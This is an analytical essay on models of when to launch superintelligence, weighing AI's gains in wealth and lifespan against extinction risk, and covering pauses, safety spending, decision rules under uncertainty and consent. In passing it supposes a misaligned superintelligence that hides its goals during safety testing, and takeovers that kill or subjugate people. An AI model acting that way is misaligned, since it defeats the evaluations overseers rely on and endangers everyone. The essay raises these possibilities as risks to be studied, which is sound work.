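Jones counts each later year for 1% less than the one before, and a 1% yearly chance of dying reduces its value by about another 1%. Ignoring any gain in wealth, the future is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. If the death rate halves, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Giving up a certain 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile as long as the chance of extinction is below 25%. Extra wealth raises that limit by a few percentage points. With the life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom gives for people who don't age, the limit would be 46%.

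These results don't depend on caring about future generations. The 1% is Jones's discount rate minus the birth rate, so someone who counts only people now alive and discounts later years by 1% gets the same answers.

AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 10%. At the more cautious settings, where γ is 2 or 3, a planner who believed that estimate should refuse the gamble if AI brings only wealth, even infinite wealth, but accept it if AI's medical advances also double life expectancy.

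### Growth and cures without AI

That case depends heavily on what would happen to the death rate without AI. Jones assumes it would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would also halve it, but fifty years later than AI, the acceptable risk drops from 25% to about 16%, counting only the benefit of longer lives. The limit is 8% if the delay is twenty years and 4.5% if it is ten. With either of these shorter delays, a planner facing a 10% risk should refuse.

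Growth without AI has a similar effect. In Jones's first model, consumption stops growing once the AI is turned off. Houlden lets it grow by 2% a year instead, and also spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another of his cases, the planner should no longer use the AI at all. The change matters less when AI brings growth of 30% a year, because it makes people so rich that they gain little from another 2%.

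### Counting people who do not exist yet

The second model's results are strangest when the far future counts almost as much as the present. With infinite consumption, a γ of 2 and no change in the death rate, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

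The 91% comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with so little discounting that growth outweighs everything else. He also gives an example in which the number of births per year stays constant and people live twice as long. The total amount of life then doubles, and the highest acceptable risk is 50%.

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* because he compared hurrying with a delay of a few years in a future of billions of years. Jones's planner cannot delay AI, so refusing it means giving up longer lives for every generation to come.

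harsimony takes the population effect further, reasoning that AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates as well. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% in Jones's version to 52%. With fast enough growth, the planner should accept almost certain extinction, and a society that took such gambles repeatedly would eventually lose one. harsimony therefore tries two versions in which extra people add less and less value. The milder one gives 36% and the stronger one 8%.

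The 36% figure is doubtful because it comes from valuing a population by its logarithm and setting today's population to one. The logarithm of one is zero, so the people already alive add nothing to the total, and only population growth adds to it. The 8% figure is more believable. It comes from a version in which adding people to today's population hardly matters, so it is close to Jones's 7.1% for infinite consumption alone.

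Jones also concedes that his planner is indifferent between an event certain to kill a random tenth of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is a special loss will think the second case is much worse, and should want lower limits than the ones in the table.

### Risks that change, and the missing tyrant

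There is little reason to expect a constant hazard rate, though it is convenient to assume one. Most of the danger could come early. If the AI carried a 20% risk of extinction in its first year and none afterwards, a planner who survived that year would have no reason to switch it off. Bottlenecks might also slow growth, so that the danger arrives before the wealth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that growth requires automating nearly every weak link in the economy, whereas an attacker with a powerful AI has to break only one.

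The risk might also rise as AI spreads through the economy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) models a hazard rate that rises with consumption. One version lets the hazard rise without limit, and another caps it. In the capped version, whenever γ is above 1, the planner should tolerate very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. So Jones's cautious result about consumption does not depend on the hazard being constant. In an online summary with the same title, Growiec says that in some cases people should prefer not to develop the technology at all.

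Jones's models leave out subjugation. People end up either rich or dead, and utility depends only on consumption, so a person kept in luxury by machines scores as high as a free person with the same consumption. We can add subjugation to the single gamble on unlimited wealth, where life today scores 6 and the prize scores 7. If subjugation has a 5% chance and life under kind machines scores 5, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 14% to 13%. If the machines are cruel and life under them scores −6, as bad as life today is good, the limit falls to 5%. Once the chance of cruel rule reaches about 8%, the gamble is not worth taking even with no risk of extinction.

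### Pausing and paying to reduce the risk

Jones's planner also has no way to make the AI safer. Houlden adds one, a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With AI growth at 30%, the pause makes things worse in most of his cases because it delays the gains from AI. It helps only if utility is not sharply curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The curvature probably matters because a planner with sharply curved utility runs the AI for only a few years, which leaves little risk for a pause to reduce. But the largest gain from pausing is 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%.

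Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original table favoured pausing in only a few cases. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made the program pick the best choice among similar ones instead of the best overall. The corrected results favour pausing in more cases, so the original table is not evidence against a long pause. He stresses that any benefit comes from the safety research people do during the pause, not from waiting itself.

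How much to spend on such research is the subject of Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. It starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones writes the best share of income to spend, s, as

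s/(1−s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180. With values he considers low for all three, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's central case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The case also gives no weight to future generations.

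| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

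These totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years' income. The model seems to measure income by the decade but the value of life in years of consumption, which makes the benefit ten times too large. With matching units, the best spending in the central case would be zero, and 15.8% would be best if the risk were 10% instead of 1%.

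Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of 10% can therefore still defend spending very large sums on safety. Defending that spending at a risk of 1% requires evidence that the first dollars do much more good than Jones assumes. The first dollars might do more good, since the most promising safety projects would presumably get money first, but nobody has measured how much spending reduces the chance of extinction.

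In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on AI safety. He thinks AI companies underspend because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down cannot stop its rivals, and each believes it is safer than the others, so each keeps racing. As one remedy, he suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

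## Weighing years of life: Bostrom's models of when to launch

Jones's planner mostly can't change how dangerous AI is. Houlden lets her pause, but her main choice is still how long to run the AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on how long to wait before launch. Delay might make superintelligence safer, but many people will die in the meantime. He measures both effects in years of life, so wealth matters only if it makes those years better.

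Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years of better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play goes home healthy.

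That is true of each person, but people die one at a time and their children live on. A failed operation kills only the patient, whereas a failed launch would also kill her children and prevent any grandchildren. The comparison therefore fits best if only people now alive count. Bostrom explicitly adopts this person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. "Astronomical Waste" took the impersonal view and put safety far ahead of speed. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

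### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers two choices, launching a superintelligence today or never launching one. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

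(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The general version of the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. In the basic case, these are 1/40 and 1/1,400. q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra years already make up most of the sum.

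Other assumptions matter much more. The first row of the table is Bostrom's basic case, and the rest apply his reasoning to different numbers.

| Assumption | Launching raises the expected total if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Survivors live 1,400 years on average, against 40 without superintelligence | 97% |
| Ordinary medicine would also give people a one-in-ten chance of the 1,400 years | 87% |
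| Survivors of the launch have only a one-in-ten chance of the 1,400 years, and otherwise live 40 | 77% |
| Each later year counts for 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| Survivors of the launch live 60 years | 33% |
| Survivors have a one-in-ten chance of the 1,400 years, and later years count for 3% less | 7% |

In the third row, survivors can expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so the threshold is 1 − 40/176, or about 77%. It stays high because even a tenth of 1,400 years is much longer than an ordinary life.

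Discounting removes most of that advantage. At a discount rate of 3%, 40 years count as 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, and 1,400 years count as 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33, because the rate is added to the yearly chance of dying. The long life is then worth less than twice the short one, and the threshold falls to 44%. Jones's method gave a similar limit of 46% for people who live 1,400 years, using a lower discount rate but a longer life without AI.

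Together, the two changes lower the threshold to 7%, which is below AI researchers' median risk estimate of 10%. Neither change is extreme. Someone who discounts at 3% cares half as much about a year of her life 23 years from now as about this year, and many people plan for retirement as if they cared even less. Philosophers often call such a preference irrational, and anyone who agrees should reject the discount and keep a threshold of 77%. But whether survivors would really live for 1,400 years is a factual question, and Bostrom's basic model simply assumes that they would.

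### Waiting for a safer launch

Nobody has to choose between today and never. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate until the launch. He finds the wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk (about 0.105 if the risk shrinks by 10% a year). If the expression in square brackets is one or less, it is best to launch immediately.

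If the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year, the best wait is only eight months. A year of research would cut the risk by two percentage points, raising the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%. That is a 2.5% improvement, but 2.5% of people would die during the same year. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and each further year of research removes less risk than the last, so waiting soon stops being worthwhile.

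These are some of Bostrom's results, before any discounting:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

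Long waits are best only when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research reduces the risk quickly, it is soon low enough to accept, and most people would die of old age before research made much difference if it hardly worked at all.

Missing the best launch date by a few years can make little difference to life expectancy. With a risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year, an immediate launch gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal eight months adds less than one year. Waiting three years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy by about eight years, or less than 1%, and reduces the risk to 15%. So in this example, someone who cares even a little about future generations has a good reason to wait longer than eight months.

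### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. First he discounts later years by 3%. Then he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally he applies diminishing marginal utility to years of life, so that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. The table shows the best wait when the risk shrinks by 10% a year.

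| Model | Risk today is 20% | Risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also bring diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it makes distant centuries less valuable, while the danger of dying at the launch counts almost as much as before. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better than life now, because impatient people don't want to put off the improvement.

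People should wait less if life after the launch would be better, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, they would want to maximise their chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that shrinks by 10% a year, this model's formula implies that they should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%.

The allowance for diminishing returns is fairly small. Bostrom takes it from studies of how people value health and length of life. Leaving discounting aside, it implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying today and living 102 more years. Bostrom himself notes that few people would risk a coin flip on their lives to double their remaining years. Many of them would presumably refuse 102 years too, and anyone that cautious should wait longer than the times in the last row of the table.

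Launching after a short wait can still be dangerous. In the final version of this model, if the risk starts at 20% or more and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still between 18% and 22%. That is about twice the researchers' median estimate, so on these assumptions, people who accept the median should launch immediately.

### Moving fast and then pausing

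The pace of safety research will probably vary. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once one has been built and is ready to launch, they can examine it directly and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" of rapid progress at that stage, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in the risk |
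|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after it is ready | About 4 months | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

On these figures, the first four months of a pause remove about 30% of the risk, and the first year and four months remove almost half. If a system is ready today and carries a 20% risk, the best pause lasts a year and four months, which lowers the risk to about 10%. The best pause lasts about four months if the risk is 5%, and a little over six years if it is 80%.

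All three of those pauses end exactly when a stage ends. The conclusion that a short pause is best therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption that the most productive period of safety research will be short. It's a reasonable guess, since engineers often find a machine's worst faults soon after they can test the real thing. But early tests would miss a fault that appears only after years of use. If the productive period lasted five years, the best pause would probably be much longer.

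The model also gives a reason to develop the system quickly before pausing, and Bostrom sums up the combined advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that a system would normally be ready in ten years, that the risk today is 20%, and that research would reduce it by 5% a year until the system is ready. If developers could have the system ready immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for a year and four months, and launch at a risk of about 10%. At the normal pace, the best plan would be to pause for four months and launch at a risk of about 8%. People now alive would accept the two extra percentage points of risk in order to launch about nine years earlier.

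The advice works only if the developers who hurried can then stop. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because it needs no new law and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. In the example above, if rivals prevented any pause, the risk at launch would be 20% for developers who hurried, compared with about 12% after ten years of research at the normal pace.

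Governments could arrange a longer pause, but Bostrom lists many ways it might go wrong. It might come too early, so that people lose patience before a pause would do the most good. Research might move to military projects or to less cooperative countries. Chips might keep improving in the meantime, which could make progress explosive once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and enforcing a worldwide ban might lead to tyranny. He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check compliance. He gives no probabilities for the dangers of a pause, and the dangers of racing ahead would also have to be assessed before anyone could say which policy is riskier.

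Changes in the ordinary death rate would also affect how long the best pause is. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them, because they could help people make weapons immediately, while new medicines need trials. If the death rate doubled, the best pauses would be shorter.

A treatment for ageing that arrived before superintelligence would have the opposite effect. Suppose a system with a 50% risk is ready today, and ordinary medicine already offers a life expectancy of 1,400 years. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause is about fifteen years. Some readers complain that Bostrom treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is strong, because people would lose far less by waiting if Amodei is right that AI short of superintelligence could double the human lifespan.

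### What tests could add

In the models so far, the planner knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom's most elaborate model drops this assumption. The initial risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time.

Tests of this kind can separate very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 80%, two passes raise the probability that its risk is 10% to 95%. The tests are much worse at finer distinctions. If the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, two passes raise the probability of the lower risk to only 56%.

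If the system can be tested before launch, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, this lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15% to 17%. People gain in both cases, because in the second the shorter wait outweighs the added risk.

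The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. If a misaligned superintelligence hid its goals during testing, researchers would learn very little from its passing, and a rule that allows an earlier launch after a pass could speed up the launch of the systems they most need to stop.

### Who has most to gain from hurrying

The average person in these models has 40 years left, but the best time to launch depends on how long a person has left. With a 3% discount rate, launching immediately is better than never launching for a man with ten years left if the risk is below 76%, but for a student with sixty years left only if it is below 34%. With no discounting, and a risk that starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year, the man should want an immediate launch, while the student should want to wait about four years.

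Bostrom argues that poor and sick people should also favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many theories of justice give extra weight to people who are badly off, and he thinks these theories should usually favour launching sooner. This holds only if the benefits reach those people. A poor farmer who would never get the treatment for ageing has little to gain from an early launch, but faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

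Bostrom rejects the view, held by some people, that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. That view would give more weight to the interests of the young and make a later launch best. He rejects it partly because old people themselves seem to disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. He also considers grandparents who would rather wait for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks younger people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly balances this.

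### Adding the generations to come

An earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, shows how much the answer changes when future people count. It balances two dangers, the risk of the launch itself and the risk of a different disaster while people wait. The best time to launch comes when a year of safety research improves the chance of surviving the launch by the same percentage as the yearly background danger takes away. If m is that yearly danger and the launch risk shrinks at a rate r, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

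m/(m + r).

For someone who cares only about people now alive, m is a person's yearly chance of dying, or 2.5%. For someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live, m is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than the launch. Ordinary deaths make little difference in this case, because new generations replace the old. The calculations below again start with a launch risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year.

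| Yearly danger while people wait | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance that a person now alive dies | 19% | 5 months |
| 1% chance of an existential catastrophe | 9% | 8 years |
| 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe | 0.09% | 51 years |

The wait in the first row is slightly shorter than Bostrom's eight months because he also counts the years people live before the launch.

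The two views lead to different launch dates across a wide range of risks. If superintelligence carries a 10% risk today, the first row implies an immediate launch, while a planner who faces a 0.1% background danger should wait about 22 years. That planner would eventually launch even if research stopped making superintelligence safer, because a constant background danger would destroy humanity sooner or later. This reason to launch depends on the model's assumption that a successful launch removes the danger.

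Most people's values probably lie somewhere between the two views. One reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated his results for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 20% risk, that sacrifice allows a wait of about eleven years, which lowers life expectancy from 1,121 years to 1,006 and the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is worth a tenth of her own life expectancy should therefore reject the short waits, and she doesn't have to accept anything as demanding as total utilitarianism to do so.

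### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The threshold of 97% attracted the sharpest criticism. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models could also represent the share of people the launch is expected to kill. A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a launch certain to kill a random 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would therefore leave average life expectancy no lower than never launching. Almost everyone would find such a launch horrible. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think it better than a 97% chance of extinction, since about 250 million survivors could rebuild.

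Bostrom replied that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that describing it this way could be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. The later models include some of what it omits, such as diminishing returns. He added that killing people on purpose may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery would produce extreme inequality between those who live and those who die. His explanation of what the model shows is convincing. His distinction between killing and letting technology advance is weaker, because a company that launches a system it believes to be very dangerous is doing more than letting technology advance.

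Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the same reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose that people in 1300 had believed in a ritual with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. Their life expectancy would have risen to 70 years, so under the simple model they should have performed it. If they had, probably nobody alive today would have been born. A strict defender of the person-affecting view could answer that this would have been no loss to us. Most people would be uncomfortable with that answer, which suggests that they don't hold the strict view.

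Bostrom doesn't hold the person-affecting view either. He says in the discussion that it isn't obviously correct and that it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. He examines it because it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views, and he thinks it useful to study one part at a time. Philosophers often work this way, and he points out that his earlier papers did the same with the impersonal view.

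The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this defence too convenient. He reads the paper as an argument for rushing, and thinks its stated limits allow Bostrom to disown the conclusion whenever someone attacks it. In his view, an author is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other half is published. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy, but the paper ends with a slogan that sounds like a policy recommendation, and readers may remember only the slogan. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a blog post that introduced the paper to a wider audience, consists mainly of the abstract, where the comparison with surgery comes before any mention of the person-affecting view.

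Häggström also objects that the models include well-being but leave out most of what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject the whole idea of risking an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to a thousand, even if the risk were only 1%. People may want the world to continue after them, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He thinks AI might help people understand their world, since most already can't explain how their own devices work, and he says that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the analysis he has postponed. This is a significant concession, because the wish is common even among people who have never heard of the impersonal view.

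The models also leave out any outcome worse than death. Several critics point out that a superintelligence, or the people who control it, might keep others alive in misery. The long lives that make a good outcome so valuable in Bostrom's models would also make this one much worse. Suppose that life under such a ruler also lasts 1,400 years and that each year of it is ten times as bad as a year of free life is good. Even with no risk of extinction, launching would then be worse than never launching if the chance of that outcome were above about 9%.

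The same gap affects one of his more surprising remarks, that people might tolerate even a 100% chance of misalignment because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. In the simple model, a takeover that killed half of humanity would leave the average life expectancy at 700 years. But this assumes that the survivors get the full 1,400 years and enjoy them as much as they would under a friendly system. A system that spared people out of slight concern for them might not cure ageing.

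Critics also use Bostrom's comparison with surgery against him. One says that the utilitarian planner in his models schedules the operation without asking the patient, and Häggström is shocked that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom answers that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can help her make it. But with superintelligence, the patients are more than eight billion people who disagree about whether to have the operation.

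## Choosing under uncertainty, and who may choose

The eight billion patients in Bostrom's comparison disagree about the odds of the operation and about what would count as a good result. Even one person deciding for all of them would probably be unsure of both, and would still need a rule for choosing.

### Four rules, four answers

The table lists her four options. Its numbers are invented, and life as it is today scores 0. A pause makes extinction less likely, but it also makes the end of disease and poverty less likely, because it may turn into a permanent ban. A lasting setback could be a world war that people survive.

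| Option | Disease and poverty end (+100) | Life goes on as today (0) | Lasting setback (−20) | Extinction (−100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Pause for two years | 70% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Pause for twenty years | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Never launch | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

She could maximise expected value, avoid the worst case, give bad outcomes extra weight (here, by counting them three times), or maximise her chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one at least as good as today.

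| Option | Expected value | Worst case | Total with bad outcomes tripled | Chance of an acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 65 | −100 | 35 | 85% |
| Pause for two years | 59 | −100 | 37 | 85% |
| Pause for twenty years | 44 | −100 | 32 | 90% |
| Never launch | −4 | −20 | −12 | 80% |

Each rule leads to a different choice. Expected value favours launching now, tripling the bad outcomes favours the short pause, maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome favours the long pause, and the worst-case rule favours never launching.

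Tiny chances of vast stakes can dominate an expected value calculation. Suppose that a twenty-year pause raises the chance that people will settle the galaxies by one in a million, and that such a future is worth 100 million on this scale. The pause's score then rises by 100 points, from 44 to 144, and the rest of the table no longer matters. Someone else could attach the same one in a million to launching now. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. One remedy is to ignore very small chances, but a person who ignored every risk of death below one in a thousand would ignore a thousand separate risks of one in two thousand each, which together have a 39% chance of killing her. Fanaticism doesn't undermine ordinary worries about AI, though, because the researchers' median estimate of 10% is not tiny.

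Choosing the option with the least bad worst case requires no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody trusts them. The philosopher John Rawls defended this rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but only for special circumstances. People must be unable to estimate the chances, care little about gaining more than the safest option guarantees, and risk intolerable results if they choose anything else. A healthy woman who likes her life might care little about gaining more, but a man dying of leukaemia would care a great deal. The rule also treats a one-in-a-million chance of disaster the same as an even chance. If an asteroid could kill everyone even under a permanent ban, the worst case is −100 in every row and the rule can't rank the options.

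Giving bad outcomes extra weight is a compromise, and the best choice depends on how much weight they get. Launching now is best if the weight is below 2.5, the two-year pause if it is between 2.5 and 4, and the twenty-year pause if it is between 4 and 25. Nobody can show that any one of these weights is correct. Defenders of expected value also object that −100 was supposed to include everything bad about extinction, so tripling it double-counts that badness. One reply is that the weight measures how willing a person is to gamble when she can't play again and let her luck even out. That is a good reply for someone who risks only her own life, but it leaves open whose willingness to gamble should count when she risks other people's lives.

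Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome would suit someone who wants to avoid disaster and doesn't need the best outcome. But this rule treats all unacceptable outcomes as equally bad, so extinction counts as no worse than a setback. The answer also depends largely on what counts as acceptable. If only the end of disease and poverty does, launching now has the best chance of achieving it.

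The probabilities can matter more than the decision rule. If launching now carries a 25% risk of extinction instead of 15%, and the chance of the good outcome is ten percentage points lower, the expected value of launching now falls to 45. The two-year pause is then better even for someone who gives bad outcomes no extra weight.

### When the moral theory is in doubt

She may also be unsure whether to count only people now alive or everyone who might ever live. One way to handle this is to weight each theory by her credence in it (the probability she gives that it is true) and choose the option with the highest average value.

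Suppose that a ten-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but 400 million people die during it from diseases that superintelligence would have cured. One per cent of the 8.2 billion people now alive is 82 million, so the delay loses about 320 million more of their lives than it saves. If future people count too, and there could be 10²³ of them (the lower of Bostrom's figures in "Astronomical Waste"), the delay saves an expected 10²¹ lives. Someone who gave the view that future people count one chance in a trillion would still have to delay, because a trillionth of 10²¹ is a billion, which is more than 320 million.

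Weighting by credence therefore favours delay almost regardless of what she believes, which is fanaticism again. She could rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst option is the same size in each. In a choice between launching now and waiting ten years, she would then always follow the theory she finds more probable, so 90% confidence in the person-affecting view would mean launching now. But neither theory implies that she should or shouldn't rescale.

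Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a "moral parliament" instead. A decision-maker imagines that each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and that the delegates bargain before voting. They bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes would decide the outcome, which gives minorities something to trade. Bostrom, answering critics of his paper on timing, says the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament.

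Suppose this caucus has 60 seats and the impersonal view has 40. In Bostrom's example with a 20% risk, waiting three years instead of the ideal eight months reduced the life expectancy of people now alive by less than 1%. The larger caucus would therefore give up little by agreeing to three years, perhaps in return for a fixed end date and more money for medicine. A parliament would probably settle on a pause of some years rather than an immediate launch or a ban. The result depends on bargaining rules that nobody has agreed on, but enormous stakes under one theory would not be enough to decide it.

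Some of the seats might go to theories that don't add up lives, and their delegates would ask whether anyone has the right to take the gamble.

### Who gains from an early launch

Suppose a launch today has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a launch in ten years has a 5% chance. A sick woman of eighty has a 15% chance of being alive in ten years, and her healthy grandson of twenty has a 99% chance. The table shows how likely each is to live to see a successful launch.

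| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 70% | 14% |
| Grandson | 70% | 94% |

The grandmother and grandson could agree on every fact and still want different dates. Anyone who gives extra weight to people who are badly off has to ask which of the two is worse off. The grandmother has less time left, but the grandson has lived fewer years. Bostrom argues that years already lived are the wrong measure. He describes two patients, aged ten and twenty, with a genetic condition that will kill them both at thirty. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. He thinks the ten-year-old has no stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

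Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. Given recent trends, he thinks people of about eighty in rich countries can expect the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. That would give the grandmother's interests extra weight. But it is a weak reason for exposing her grandson to a 30% risk, because the difference in total lifespan is probably a few years, while a failed launch could shorten his life by sixty.

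People don't always want what is good for them according to these calculations. Häggström, who is 58, should gain more from faster AI development than most of his students, yet he finds the case for it abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### Consent, and deaths from delay

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. Many opponents of launching superintelligence apply the same standard to it. They argue that a launch would be wrong even if it raised average life expectancy, because it would put everyone's life at risk and almost nobody has agreed to that.

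The usual reply is that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. A government that bans the technology bears some responsibility for those deaths, since it stops people who might have found cures.

The reply is right that no option has everyone's consent, but launching and delaying are still not morally equivalent. A dying man may take an experimental drug that has a 30% chance of killing him, but not one that has the same chance of killing his neighbours, even if he will die without it. Most people think his neighbours' claim not to be killed is stronger than his claim to be helped. Consent works in medicine because each patient decides for himself, but nobody can launch a superintelligence that affects only volunteers.

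However, requiring everyone's consent would forbid too much. Nobody could build an airport, for example, because a plane might crash on someone who never flies. People tolerate that risk because it is tiny, most of them benefit from air travel, and voters can change the rules. A launch with a 10% risk of extinction is far too risky to meet the first condition, but it could meet the other two if the public had a real say and a share in the benefits.

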